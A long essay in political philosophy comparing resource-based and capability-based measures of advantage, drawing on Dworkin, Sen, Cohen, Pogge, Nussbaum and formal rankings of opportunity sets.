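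Williams thinks the insurance test also has the advantage of limiting what others must pay. If a treatment is so expensive that people would not insure for it, a society need not provide it even to its worst-off members. The limit comes from people's preferences and the prices of different goods, so officials do not have to decide what counts as normal participation in society. They would still have to estimate what insurance people would buy in a market that doesn't exist.

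### Equal before the risk or after it?

Otsuka objects that fair insurance does not always produce equal resources. He accepts some unequal outcomes, such as when someone turns down a reasonably priced policy that would have compensated her fully. But suppose no such policy exists for blindness. Someone who buys the best cover available and then goes blind will still prefer the position of people who can see. If the envy test applies to everything people have, including their eyesight, this distribution fails it. Passing the test could mean making everyone else much poorer until nobody was better placed than the people with the worst disabilities, which Otsuka calls "mutually shared misery".

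Dworkin replied that people should face equal risks, but need not remain equal after some have good luck and others bad. Otsuka tested this by imagining a severe mental illness that everyone is equally likely to develop. At first nobody can treat it or insure against it. In another version, people can buy very expensive insurance for a treatment that barely works. Then researchers discover a cure, and cheap insurance covers it. Otsuka thinks the cure clearly brings society closer to equality of resources. Dworkin denied this, because people had faced the same risk on the same terms all along.

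Williams defends Dworkin by distinguishing two senses of justice. In the first, justice concerns how people and institutions should respond to the facts, so a misfortune that nobody can prevent or relieve is neither just nor unjust. In the second, it is a feature of the distribution itself, so a world with an incurable illness can be less just than one without it. Williams takes Dworkin's theory to concern only the first sense, so the cure may make the world more just in the second sense without making resources more equal.

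This makes Dworkin's position consistent but his theory less useful as a measure of advantage. The people who develop the incurable illness are worse off than everyone else, whether or not anyone can help them. If we compare only people's chances beforehand, which were equal, we miss that difference.

Otsuka also applies Dworkin's reply to money. If equal risk is enough, the castaways could hand out clamshells by lottery, as long as everyone had the same chance to insure against drawing a small share. But Dworkin said that the auction would have no appeal if some people began it with more money than others. He might answer that clamshells, unlike eyesight, are easy to share equally, so there is no reason to gamble with them. That seems right, but it means that equal risk is sometimes only a substitute for equal resources.

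### Does equality of capability collapse into something else?

In *Sovereign Virtue*, Dworkin argued that Sen had not found an alternative to both welfare and resources. Sen's examples of functionings include complex achievements such as being happy and having self-respect. If justice requires people to be equally capable of these, Dworkin thought, it requires equality of welfare. If Sen means only that differences in people's achievements should come from their choices and personalities, not from differences in their wealth or their physical and mental powers, then Dworkin thought he was asking for equality of resources. Silva, in *Recursos e Capacidades*, describes Dworkin's thesis as the claim that Sen's theory is a variant of Dworkin's own.

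Dworkin's argument about welfare is the weaker part of his case. Happiness can be one functioning among many, and someone who measures capability will still record that a cheerful person cannot leave her house. Theorists can also limit the demand for equality to basic functionings such as mobility and nourishment. The argument would be stronger against a version of the capability approach that weighted every functioning by the satisfaction it gives the person.

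The claim about resources is harder to answer because Dworkin's list already includes Ruth's disability. Williams contested the claim but did not convince Dworkin. Pierik and Robeyns (2007) tried to settle the dispute in *Resources versus Capabilities: Social Endowments in Egalitarian Theory*. They argue that the two theories differ partly in how well they can assess social structures that affect what people's characteristics are worth to them.

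Suppose that a man and a woman have the same wealth, health and talents, and that both want children and a full-time career. People in their town expect mothers to stay at home. He can have both because he can easily find a wife who will look after the children, but she has to choose because she cannot find a husband who will do the same. This difference does not come from their personal or impersonal resources, which are the same.

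Money might pay for a nanny, but it would leave the custom in place. Rawls discussed a similar case in the *Restatement*, where he wrote that if women's greater share of childcare is a main cause of their inequality, society should either equalise the work or compensate women for it. One proposal he mentioned would entitle a wife who raises the children to half of what her husband earns during the marriage. This would protect her from poverty after a divorce, but it wouldn't give her the career. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best way to increase people's capabilities may be to oppose a racist or sexist social climate rather than to raise incomes.

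Dworkin has a response to some of these cases. His "principle of independence" requires the castaways to correct the auction for the effects of prejudice. For example, if white residents bid together to keep black families out of a district, the prices do not give everyone a fair share. In *Capabilities, Resources and Systematic Injustice*, Browne and Stears develop this principle and apply it to gender inequality. They argue that it lets a resource theory identify structural inequalities that the capability approach misses.

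This is a good reason not to assume that resource theories must ignore social norms. But the principle works by changing the conditions under which people trade, and it adds nothing to the list of the woman's resources. We would still have to look at her options to find out that she cannot combine a career with children. The principle is also easiest to apply where other people are prejudiced, but in her town each man may prefer a wife who stays at home, without thinking less of women.

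### Cohen's "midfare"

The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed with Sen that measures of goods and measures of satisfaction both leave something out, but he thought Sen had misdescribed what they omit. In *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities*, Cohen (1990) called the states that goods produce in people "midfare". Being nourished, for example, comes after having food but before any satisfaction from being fed.

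Cohen pointed out that goods can benefit people in several ways. A bicycle enables someone to ride, and she can gain more by riding it. Goods can also improve people's condition without their doing anything. Food nourishes a baby who cannot feed himself, and insecticide protects people from malaria while they sleep. Cohen thought it misleading to call these last benefits capabilities, because the people who receive them don't exercise any ability.

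He therefore objected that Sen used "capability" sometimes to mean what goods do for a person, which is midfare, and sometimes to mean what she is able to achieve. The case for looking beyond goods and satisfaction supports measuring midfare, but we need a further argument, such as Sen's comparison of fasting with starving, to show that we should measure options too.

Sen replied that living without malaria does make people freer, because they would choose to live that way, even if a public health agency brings it about. This is a reasonable use of "freedom", but it is wider than the ordinary idea of having options. People in a town that has eliminated malaria don't choose whether to catch it there. Cohen's distinction is worth keeping because a person's condition can improve while her choices stay the same.

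Cohen himself proposed, in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), that people should have equal "access to advantage". He used "advantage" to mean a mixture that includes resources and welfare. He preferred "access" to "opportunity" because a person can have the opportunity to get something but be too weak to get it, and he thought such weakness should count.

Cohen argued that resources are not enough, even on Dworkin's definition, using the example of a man who can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards. An expensive medicine prevents the pain. Most people would agree that he has a claim to the medicine, even though he has no difficulty moving his arms. A defender of resources could say that he lacks the power to move them without pain. Cohen answered that this description appeals to the man's welfare, since his claim comes from the pain. A capability measure can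 include freedom from pain as a functioning, but then it too takes account of how people feel.

### Where a longer list still differs

Counting bodily powers as resources answers the simplest form of Sen's objection, because Ruth and Karl no longer have equal resources. Whether a longer list of resources amounts to a capability measure depends on how much it includes and how we compare people whose resources differ.

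In Sen's formal model, a person's capability set Q depends partly on F, the set of ways in which she can use her goods. Dworkin's personal resources cover the part of F that comes from her body and mind. We could also count local customs, the climate and the design of buildings as resources. Two people with the same complete list of resources would then have the same Q.

But a list that long is hardly a list of resources. A custom about motherhood is not a means that anyone holds, and we would include it only because we had already found that it limits what some people can do. Partly for this kind of reason, authors disagree about how to classify Dworkin's theory. Kelleher (2013), in *Capabilities versus Resources*, uses "resources" only for external things such as money and land, so he does not count the theory as resourcist. Bojer observes that all theories of distributive justice are in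 some sense resourcist, because they all concern the distribution of economic goods.

Even with a complete list of each person's resources, we would still need a way to compare two people whose lists differ, as Ruth's and Karl's do. Dworkin compares them by what people would bid at the auction or pay for insurance. In the numerical example, the fair shares are then 129.4 units of money for Ruth and 99.4 for Karl. Ruth can then buy at most about 32 units of mobility, while Karl can buy 99. She can also buy more nourishment than he can, so her capability set is not simply smaller than his. Someone who thinks everyone should be able to get about would still say she has too little, even though she has received everything the average person would have insured for.

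The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction, when people with different resources have the same capabilities. Suppose one town levels every entrance, so that a unit of mobility costs a wheelchair user 1, as it does everyone else. In another town the entrances have steps, but a wheelchair user owns a powered chair that climbs them at no extra cost. With the same income, the two women could reach the same combinations of nourishment and mobility, although one relies on a public facility and the other on her own equipment. A capability measure ranks them as equal, but a list of resources shows which of them would lose her mobility if she moved to the other's town without her equipment.

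## Which measure could a society apply in public?

A person can agree with Sen that Ruth is worse off than Karl because she can get to fewer places, and still not want the tax office to assess how much each citizen is able to do. Citizens need a public criterion of justice, a standard they can all use to judge their institutions, see whether their society is just, and work out what they owe one another. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued that we should choose between resources and capabilities by asking which gives the better public criterion. He thought neither Sen nor Martha Nussbaum, the other main developer of the capability approach, had produced one that could compete with Rawls's principles.

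### What officials can find out

In a story by Sen, a woman named Annapurna has work for only one of three labourers. Dinu is the poorest, Bishanno is the unhappiest, and Rogini has a disease that the wages would allow her to cure. Sen expects us to favour Rogini, whose capabilities would improve the most. Pogge replies that even if we do, different principles may apply to institutions, because the story concerns one person's choice. Annapurna can ask three people about their lives, but a tax office has to apply one set of rules to millions of strangers.

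Such rules can refer to money fairly easily. Incomes appear on payslips, and a government can take €50 from one person and give it to another. It can't transfer the ability to walk, and it has to infer people's options, as researchers do. Even with full information, it may be unclear who has a capability. Begon (2013), in *Policy Without Paternalism*, discusses a couple with small children. Either could take a demanding job, but only if the other didn't. We could say both have the capability to take such a job, or neither, or only one. Begon suggests people don't have a capability if it depends on someone else's choices in this way.

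A lack of information can properly affect which criterion a society chooses, and Pogge illustrates this with pay. Suppose we think people should earn more for working longer and harder, but not for being born with more talent. He writes a person's contribution as

C = L × H × N,

where L is the number of hours she works, H is how hard she works, and N represents her natural talents. We can measure H as a share of her full capacity, and N as the most she could contribute in an hour.

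An employer may be able to estimate that she contributes $20 an hour, which is H × N. That is half her capacity if she could contribute at most $40, and a fifth if she could contribute $100. To find out which, we would need to know how well she would do in every other job she might have taken. She would also have a reason to hide her talents if her pay depended on the answer. Rawls's index, with leisure added, requires only her income and her hours. Pogge defends this as a practical compromise, since nobody can separate effort from talent.

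Anderson (2010), in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*, also wants a public criterion and argues that capabilities can provide one. In her view, publicity rules out subjective measures such as happiness, but literacy, health and mobility are as objective as income. A reading test shows whether someone can read, even if she never chooses to. Anderson also thinks capabilities are a better guide than resources for public services, especially health and education. If two schools spend the same amount per pupil but the pupils at one of them can't read, parents need to know about the difference in reading more than the equal spending.

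Testing one ability is much easier than measuring everything a person could do, so Anderson's argument works best for a short list of basic capabilities. Resources are easiest to observe when they consist of money, but Rawls's list also includes the social bases of self-respect, which don't appear on a tax return.

### Institutions built around the average body

Pogge thinks Sen underestimates how much a resource measure can take into account. Suppose one person's best option is to sell fast food in San Diego for $900 a month, and another's is to do the same work in Alaska for $910. The second is worse off, because the extra clothes and heating cost more than $10 a month. Pogge admits that Rawls and others had overlooked such cases, but he thinks a resource measure can easily handle them by subtracting from the income whatever anyone would need to spend to do the job.

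He also argues that a resource theory can respond to many disabilities because society helps to cause them. Some people are disabled by childhood malnutrition, and others by car accidents. A society that permits cars for everyone's convenience owes something to the children they injure. On this view, a woman disabled by a childhood road accident has a stronger claim to compensation than someone born with the same disability. Sen partly agreed that causes matter. He wrote that a theory of justice has to distinguish losing a capability through illness from losing the same capability because someone violates one's liberty.

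Other disadvantages arise because institutions suit some bodies better than others. Pogge's example is a town whose traffic signals are visible but not audible. As he describes it, a capability theorist would tell a blind resident that she is less able than others to turn resources into functionings, and would give her more resources to compensate. A resource theorist would tell her that the town's arrangements suit her less well than her neighbours, so the town is treating her worse and should treat her better in some other way, such as by giving her a guide dog. If the signals were also audible, justice might not require the dog.

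Critics of Pogge have asked how he knows that the traffic signals are biased. The signals hang over the street, and nobody stops a blind person from using them. We notice the problem only when we consider whether she can cross safely, which depends on her eyesight as well as on the signals. Pogge could count safe passage, rather than the signal, as the resource. But then whether someone has the resource would depend on her body, which would make it much like a capability.

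The same thing can happen with differences that seem to have nothing to do with institutions. Suppose a village must choose between two crops for its common land, a bland one and a tastier one that contains less energy. An equal share of the bland crop would feed everyone, but a man who burns energy quickly would go hungry on the same share of the tastier one. If the village chose the tastier crop, its decision would suit some bodies better than others by Pogge's own test, but we would have to find out who would be well fed to see this.

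Pogge can accept much of this criticism. He allows theorists to use a list of capabilities to guide their choice of which resources to count, and a planner can ask what blind people need at a junction without assessing each blind resident. The criterion therefore requires no individual assessments, but it still depends on capability, because citizens who want to check whether an institution is biased have to look at what different people can do with it. This supports Anderson's claim that a capability measure deals better with discrimination against disabled people.

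The two views still differ after the town has installed audible signals, because blind people may continue to get around less well than others. Pogge thinks they have no further claim of justice if the town now treats them equally, while a capability theorist may think they do.

### Would a capability measure stigmatise people?

Pogge also objects that, to compensate people, a society would have to say that their natural endowments were worse than other people's. He calls this a "vertical" view of human differences. He prefers a "horizontal" view, on which people differ in countless ways but nobody is better or worse endowed overall.

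Most of us would gladly exchange our memory or our height for someone else's, but we would hesitate to exchange everything about ourselves. We would have to weigh extra hair against musical talent, or decide whether acne is worse than melancholy. People also tend to value the qualities they have, so athletes value athletic ability and clever people value intelligence. Pogge thinks citizens can more easily regard one another as equals because they share no ranking of whole persons.

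Pogge argues that under a capability criterion, someone who asks for compensation has to provide such a ranking. She can't just point to one disadvantage, because the people who would pay have other disadvantages. She must claim to be worse endowed overall. Pogge imagines the state sending her a letter that begins "Dear Naturally Disfavored". He took the idea from Anderson, who had invented similar letters to criticise Dworkin and those who want to equalise welfare. Many disability groups reject such labels because they fear that others will use them to justify selective abortion, or to give disabled people lower priority when medical treatment is scarce.

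This would be a strong objection to a scheme that graded everyone's body and mind. But a capability depends on a person's surroundings as well as her body, so a claim about capability need not be a claim about natural endowments. Ruth doesn't have to say that her body is worse than Karl's to complain that she cannot get into the library. If the criterion covers only a few capabilities, she doesn't have to compare herself with him overall either. As Kelleher describes it, Anderson's version entitles people to the capabilities they need to function as equal citizens. Someone who is going bald can vote, work and appear in public, so this version doesn't entitle him to a remedy for baldness.

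Pogge answers that this doesn't remove the problem. Anderson counts being able to appear in public without shame among the capabilities of an equal citizen, and she accepts that a liberal society cannot entirely stop people from shunning those they find ugly. She concludes that it might then be best for the state to offer plastic surgery, but it would be hard to make that offer tactfully.

Stigma probably depends more on the form of the help than on the measure used to justify it. Anyone who needs a ramp can use it without applying. A guide dog or a wheelchair goes to a particular person, so officials must find out who qualifies, whichever measure they use. Pogge can still say that his reason for providing the dog is more respectful, because he attributes the resident's disadvantage to the town's signals rather than to the resident's eyes.

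However, he can't say this to everyone, because some people could not meet their own basic needs even in the most inclusive society. Pogge thinks justice entitles them to the same resources as others, such as education and vaccinations. He regards any further care as a duty of humanity or solidarity, which may be very strict but gives them no right to demand that care. Some of them might find this more demeaning than a letter telling them they had a right to help.

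### Which differences count, and who pays?

Even a tactful society would have to decide how much to give. Pogge lists what its citizens would have to agree on before they could compensate people for differences in natural endowments:

- which capabilities are valuable
- how to measure what people achieve in each
- how much each matters relative to the others
- how much a person's whole set of endowments contributes to her capabilities overall

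Nussbaum has proposed a list of capabilities, which settles the first point for anyone who accepts it. Sen replied that people can often agree on some comparisons without agreeing on exact weights. Pogge agrees but thinks this does not help, because a tax law has to state an amount for every person. He gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who had severe motor neuron disease and extraordinary gifts. Pogge doubts that justice would require able-bodied labourers and clerks to pay taxes to bring Hawking's mobility closer to their own.

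Hawking is a difficult case for any measure that combines all of a person's endowments into one total. He is a less difficult case for a measure that considers mobility separately, as Sen's early proposal about basic capabilities allows. His talent for physics would then not cancel his need for a wheelchair, although his income might affect who should pay for it.

Pogge complains that capability theorists rarely discuss who should contribute the resources. If people who are badly endowed should receive more, he asks, why shouldn't people who are well endowed contribute more? He imagines six people who grow their own food in a harsh environment. One of them has a high metabolic rate and needs 50 per cent more food than the others, and producing the extra food takes six hours of labour a day. He tells the other five that, as a matter of justice, they each owe him an extra hour's work a day.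 Pogge finds this claim implausible. He thinks decent people would make sure the man had enough to eat, but out of solidarity rather than justice.

Someone who would starve without the extra food seems to have a stronger claim than an appeal to his neighbours' kindness. Pogge's intuition may depend on how the man phrases his claim, and on the fact that his neighbours would have to work longer to meet it. Still, the example shows that a public criterion has to be acceptable to the people who bear its burdens.

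The man can't settle the matter by saying that he didn't choose his metabolism. His neighbours can reply that they didn't choose theirs either, and that it would be unfair to make them work longer because of it. Pogge points out that each side assumes what it is supposed to prove. The man counts having fewer capabilities as a penalty, while his neighbours count having fewer resources as one.

Costs may also have no clear limit. If justice requires a society to raise the lowest level of capability as far as it can, it must keep spending on the person with the worst disability for as long as the spending helps her at all. A criterion that guarantees everyone a minimum has the same problem if some people cannot reach the minimum at any reasonable cost.

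Pogge concedes that Rawls's own method leads to a similar result. People behind the veil of ignorance would know that achieving their aims depends on health and energy as well as income, so they would want more resources for people with poor endowments. Pogge considers this a powerful argument against Rawls's measure. He avoids it by rejecting the veil of ignorance, on the grounds that it makes people consider only what they might receive and not whether society caused their hardship. Anyone who supports resources for Rawls's reasons can't use that reply.

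### How far apart are Sen and Pogge?

Kelleher thinks that the two best-known arguments for capability are inconclusive. One compares people like Ruth and Karl. Pogge can agree that Ruth is at a disadvantage and that others should help her, but deny that justice requires them to. The other is Sen's charge that it is fetishism to focus on goods, which are only means. Kelleher tests this by changing a story of Sen's so that three children have made a flute together. One plays better than the others, but it seems fair for each to have equal time with the flute, because each helped to make it and so has a claim to a share, whatever she can do with it.

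Kelleher finds a similar idea in Pogge's work, where people who cooperate acquire claims to a fair share of what they produce, but not to one another's bodies. Pogge accepts that, considered abstractly, it would be better if everyone had one working kidney than if some had two and others none. Most people still think that a government may not redistribute kidneys. This distinction between products and bodies helps explain why someone might restrict justice to resources. Taken strictly, though, basing claims on cooperation would leave out people who cannot contribute anything, and Pogge himself says that they have a claim to the same resources as everyone else. Kelleher accepts that contributors have claims to a fair share of what they produce, but sees no reason why these should be the only claims of justice.

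Kelleher's own proposal concerns the people who owe help, whom he calls the "supply side". It would require citizens to respond sufficiently to serious shortfalls in capability, but not necessarily to eliminate them. Most theories that guarantee a minimum start instead from the people who need help, and require society to bring them all up to a certain level. Under Kelleher's proposal, a democracy should care whether its citizens have enough education to take part in politics, and give this proper weight against its other responsibilities. It could meet its obligations even if some people never reached the desired level.

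Kelleher finds the same idea in Sen's work on human rights. Sen says that other people's rights oblige us to give "reasonable consideration" to helping, but that we may also weigh our other commitments. In an essay on the philosopher Henry Shue, Pogge similarly suggests that people might have a very strong right not to be deprived of something, and weaker rights to protection and aid. If weak rights to aid can exist, a society can have a limited duty of justice to improve someone's capabilities. This undermines Pogge's assumption that a society must either deny the duty or keep spending without limit.

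Sen and Pogge could therefore support many of the same policies. Pogge even accepts that a government may use taxes to pay for duties of humanity. They would still disagree about whether recipients can demand the help as a right, which matters if a later government wants to withdraw it to save money.

Kelleher's proposal deals better with the cost of a capability criterion than with its publicity. Citizens can check whether everyone has reached a minimum, but they would find it much harder to check whether their society has shown sufficient concern for those who haven't. Kelleher replies that we accept such vagueness elsewhere. No sharp line separates the risks sober drivers impose on others from those drunk drivers impose, yet we still consider laws against drunk driving a matter of justice.

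### The standard and its proxy

In practice, legislators draw a line for drivers by limiting the alcohol in their blood. The standard is danger to other people, and blood alcohol is a proxy for it, meaning something observable that people use to track what they care about. An exhausted driver below the limit may be more dangerous than a rested one slightly above it, but the limit follows danger reasonably well, and the police can test for it at the roadside.

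Likewise, the standard of advantage is whatever makes one person better placed than another, and a proxy is whatever officials record to estimate it. Someone who accepts Sen's standard can still use income as a proxy, as Kuklys did when she adjusted household incomes for disability. Officials could make income a better proxy for comparing Ruth with Karl by also recording whether someone uses a wheelchair and whether the local buses have ramps.

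Pogge reverses these roles. He judges institutions by the resources they give people, and uses facts about functionings as evidence that something has gone wrong. Suppose many people above the international poverty line are malnourished. If most of them live in a few countries, economists may have converted the line into local currencies incorrectly. If most are women and girls, families are probably not sharing their resources equally. If there is no such pattern, the line may be too low for everyone.

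The difficulty of observing capabilities is therefore mainly a reason to choose a convenient proxy. It doesn't settle whether Sen was right about what advantage is. Pogge's argument about what people owe one another goes further, because it concerns which disadvantages a society should correct as a matter of justice. Even if he is right, capability might be the better standard for other purposes. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and theories of justice*, many philosophers have mistaken the approach for a theory of justice, but developing such a theory is only one of its uses.

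A proxy that suits one purpose can also mislead when used for another. The Human Development Index, which Sen helped the United Nations Development Programme design, combines scores for life expectancy, education and income. Pogge examined the version published in 2002. At market exchange rates, the United States had 77 times India's income per head. Adjusting for India's lower prices reduced the ratio to 14.5. The index then used the logarithm of income, which made the American income score only 1.83 times India's.

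Taking the logarithm of income makes sense for estimating what people can do, since an extra dollar usually does less for someone who is already rich. But it hides how much rich countries could afford to give. In 1997, the fifth of the world's people living in the richest countries had 74 times the income of the fifth living in the poorest. Transferring one per cent of the richer group's income would therefore have raised the poorer group's by 74 per cent.

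The index also relied on national averages, so a country where the poorer half could expect to live to 30 and the richer half to 70 received the same life expectancy score as one where everyone could expect to live to 50. Since 2010 the United Nations has also published a version that lowers each country's score according to how unequal the country is. Averages can also distort policy once governments try to improve their scores. In 2002, a government could raise its literacy score most cheaply by teaching the adults who learned most easily and spending nothing on people with learning disabilities.

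## How can one set of options be ranked above another?

An official who knew exactly what every citizen could do would still need a way to compare their capabilities. A person's capability is a set of combinations of functionings, so judging that Karl is better placed than Ruth means ranking his set above hers. Economists call such sets "opportunity sets" or "menus" and have proposed several rules for ranking them.

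### When one set contains another

The safest rule is inclusion, which ranks a set A at least as high as a set B if A contains everything in B. With equal incomes of 100, Karl can have every combination of nourishment and mobility that Ruth can have and many that she can't, so his set ranks above hers. This ranking doesn't require deciding how much nourishment or mobility matters.

Inclusion ranks few other pairs of sets. Once Ruth's income rises to 150, neither set contains the other, so inclusion gives no ranking. It also can't rank someone who could enter any profession except the priesthood above someone who could only become a priest.

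The share of pairs that cannot be ranked by containment grows quickly with the number of options. Five options can form 31 non-empty sets, which make 465 pairs. One set contains the other in 180 of those pairs, or 39 per cent. The share of pairs where one set contains the other falls to 11 per cent with ten options and to below 1 per cent with twenty.

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a survey of these rules, Foster (2010) points out that inclusion leaves more pairs of sets unranked than any other ranking consistent with the idea that an extra option never reduces freedom. That idea has exceptions. Choosing from a long menu takes time, and if an enemy were going to choose for you, you would want a short menu with nothing terrible on it. The rules that follow assume that people choose for themselves and can ignore options they don't want.

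In *The Standard of Living*, Sen described a similar rule for comparing lives, which he called the "dominance partial ordering". One life ranks above another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else valuable. People can use this rule once they agree on what is valuable, even if they disagree about how valuable each thing is. The rule is difficult to use when something is good in some cases and bad in others. Sen expected this to happen more often with goods than with functionings. For example, a heavy coat is useful in winter and a burden in summer, but staying at a comfortable temperature is good all year.

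When one life has more nourishment and the other has more mobility, dominance doesn't rank them. Sen concluded that we then have to judge how much nourishment and mobility each matter.

### Counting the options

Counting avoids that judgement and ranks every pair of sets. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to rank sets in this way. Write A ≽ B if A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if they offer the same. The axioms are:

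- **No choice:** {x} ~ {y}. A person with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is, so all one-option sets offer the same freedom.
- **Some choice:** {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- **Independence:** if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or removing it from both, does not change their ranking.

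The theorem also assumes that the ranking is transitive, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The only ranking that satisfies all of these conditions is

A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|,

where |A| is the number of options in A.

Suppose that one traveller can use a silver, a grey or a white car, and the cars are identical apart from their paint. Another can use a silver car or a train. The axioms rank the two travellers as follows:

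1. {grey} ~ {train}, because neither set offers a choice.
2. {silver, grey} ~ {silver, train}, by adding the silver car to both sets in step 1.
3. {grey, white} ≻ {grey}, because two options are better than one.
4. {silver, grey, white} ≻ {silver, grey}, by adding the silver car to both sets in step 3.
5. {silver, grey, white} ≻ {silver, train}, from steps 2 and 4.

The same method works for sets of any size. Exchanging one option at a time, as in steps 1 and 2, shows that any two sets of equal size offer the same freedom. Steps like 3 and 4 then show that a larger set offers more.

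Most people would rank these travellers the other way round, since a choice of paint is hardly a choice of how to travel. Foster weakened the axioms one at a time to find out which one causes the problem. If an extra option need not increase freedom but can never reduce it, the axioms permit only one other ranking, in which all sets tie. If, in addition, independence applies only when we add options, the axioms also permit counting options up to a limit, beyond which extra options make no difference. With a limit of two, the travellers would tie. None of these rankings puts the car and the train ahead of the three cars, so Foster concludes that the problem lies in the no-choice axiom, under which it makes no difference what the options are like.

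Independence seems at least as much to blame. We could agree that someone who can use only the grey car has no more choice than someone who can use only the train, and no less. Adding a silver car gives the first person a second car and the second person a different way to travel, so it seems to increase their freedom by different amounts. This part of independence therefore looks wrong whenever some options are much more alike than others, though Foster treats it as uncontroversial.

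Foster defends counting options when we know only how many there are. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but people comparing real lives usually know more.

### Does measuring freedom require judging the options?

Sen argued that we can't say how much freedom people have without considering how good their options are. In an example that Foster adapts from him, one person chooses among three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another among three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". If we only count options, both people have equal freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point by comparing the option to buy a tenth brand of washing powder with the option to vote.

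Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, wrote that we cannot avoid evaluation, either in weighting different capabilities or in valuing the set from which a person chooses. Even counting options requires some evaluation, because we have to decide what counts as one option, such as whether fifty shades of grey car paint are fifty options or one.

The philosopher Ian Carter replied to this kind of objection in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) by distinguishing how much freedom a person has from how valuable it is to her. Sen had also distinguished measuring the extent of freedom from assessing its importance for a person's well-being in 1987. Carter held that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that having more of it is good in a way that does not depend on the value of the particular things it allows. If we counted only valuable options, it would be true by definition that more freedom is better.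 A government could also ban pastimes it thought worthless and claim that nobody had lost any freedom.

Carter proposed measuring the physical extent, in space and time, of the actions open to a person, instead of counting descriptions of them. A second shade of grey paint would then add almost nothing, while a train that reached new places would add more. This would not require anyone to judge train travel better than driving.

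In 1979, the philosopher Charles Taylor objected to measuring freedom by counting restricted actions. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Traffic lights stop many people several times a day, while only some people practise a religion in public, so by that measure we might have to conclude that Albanians were freer. Taylor thought we judge otherwise because religion matters more to people than driving through a junction without stopping.

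A defender of the value-free measure can answer that a red light delays a driver for a minute, while a ban on religion rules out a huge range of gatherings, buildings and books. This may give the right result for Albania, but only because the ban was so wide. A ban on one short prayer would restrict very little physical movement, yet someone who believed her salvation depended on that prayer would lose much more than a driver at a red light.

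We can therefore use a value-free measure to find out how much a person could do, but not how well placed she is. Sometimes the amount is what we need to know. For example, a prison governor deciding which prisoners to watch wants to know what each could do, including things nobody should do. But someone comparing how well off people are also has to judge how good their options are.

### Whose judgement?

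The obvious way to rank sets of options is by the preferences of the person who will choose from them. Economists normally value a set by the option she likes best and ignore the rest. As Sen pointed out, this implies that she would be no worse off if every other option disappeared. Foster gives the example of a graduate called Jill who wants to be a civil engineer. On the standard view, she is equally well off whether she chose that career from dozens or her society had closed all the others to women.

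Economists have tried to combine the quality of the best option with the number of options. One rule ranks set A above set B only if A has at least as many options, its best option is at least as good, and it does better on one of the two. When sets are drawn from five options that the person ranks without ties, this rule leaves about 10 per cent of pairs unranked, compared with 61 per cent under inclusion. Sen's stricter rule from 1991 requires that each option in B can be matched with a different option in A that is at least as good. According to Foster, it leaves about 15 per cent of pairs unranked.

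These rules still give the wrong result for the two travellers if they slightly prefer any car to the train. The set of three cars then has a best option as good as the other set's, and it has more options. Foster also thinks such rules are arbitrary unless someone explains why options a person will never choose should matter.

A person's own preferences are a poor basis for comparing her with others, because she may have adjusted them to what she can expect. Capability theorists have therefore looked for judgements that a whole society could use.

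Nussbaum supplies hers in a list of ten central capabilities, which she wants every country to guarantee in its constitution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, they are:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

She argues that a life lacking any item on the list would fall short of human dignity. She keeps the list abstract so that each country can work out the details for itself, and she remains willing to revise it.

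Nussbaum thinks the ten capabilities are too different in kind for more of one to make up for a lack of another, so she gives them no weights and says the state should bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. Suppose the minimum is 60 units of nourishment and 30 of mobility. Karl has an income of 100 units of money and can reach both minimums for 90. Ruth has the same income but needs 60 for nourishment and 120 for mobility, so she is 80 short. On Nussbaum's view, she has a claim to those 80 units, and we can work this out without deciding how much nourishment a unit of mobility is worth.

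Once she has 180 units, the list gives her no further claim, although Karl could still combine 60 units of nourishment with 40 of mobility and she could not. If a government can afford to bring people up to the minimum for health or education but not both, the list also does not help it choose between them. Critics object that a philosopher's list leaves too little for citizens to decide. Others reply that these critics misunderstand the list's status, since Nussbaum offers it to citizens as an argument and has no power to impose it.

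Sen refused to endorse any fixed list of this kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such a list would deny the relevance of values people may come to hold. He thought the people concerned should instead choose and weight capabilities through public discussion and democratic decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never explained in detail how they should do this. In a small development project, the organisers can ask the participants directly. Sabina Alkire, who works on poverty measurement, suggests asking people why they do what they do, and repeating the question until they reach basic reasons such as knowledge, friendship or play.

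Democratic weights can undervalue what someone like Ruth needs. If most voters can walk, they may give little weight to level entrances, because almost any entrance lets them in. Researchers could instead weight each capability by how much it contributes to people's satisfaction with life, but then people who have grown used to deprivation would again lower the weight of what they lack. Any fixed set of weights can also mislead if researchers just add up the weighted scores. Someone with no food gets very little from her other capabilities, so a high score for mobility should not cancel out her hunger.

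### Ranking where the weightings agree

When people disagreed about weights, Sen ranked only the cases on which the reasonable views agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with four people who value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy, because they all value health more.

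All four will oppose a policy that reduces health by one unit if it adds fewer than two units of literacy, and support it if it adds more than five. They disagree only about policies in between. This gives only a partial ordering, but it settles many more cases than dominance, which could not rank any policy that reduced one good to increase the other.

Sen accepted the remaining gaps. *The importance of incompleteness* argues for allowing them in theories of choice and examines how they should influence theories of justice. An incomplete ranking can still guide action, since a person can choose an option that no other is ranked above. In an old story, a donkey starves because it can't decide between two piles of hay. It doesn't need to rank the piles to see that eating from either is better than starving. Pogge's complaint about tax laws is harder to answer this way.

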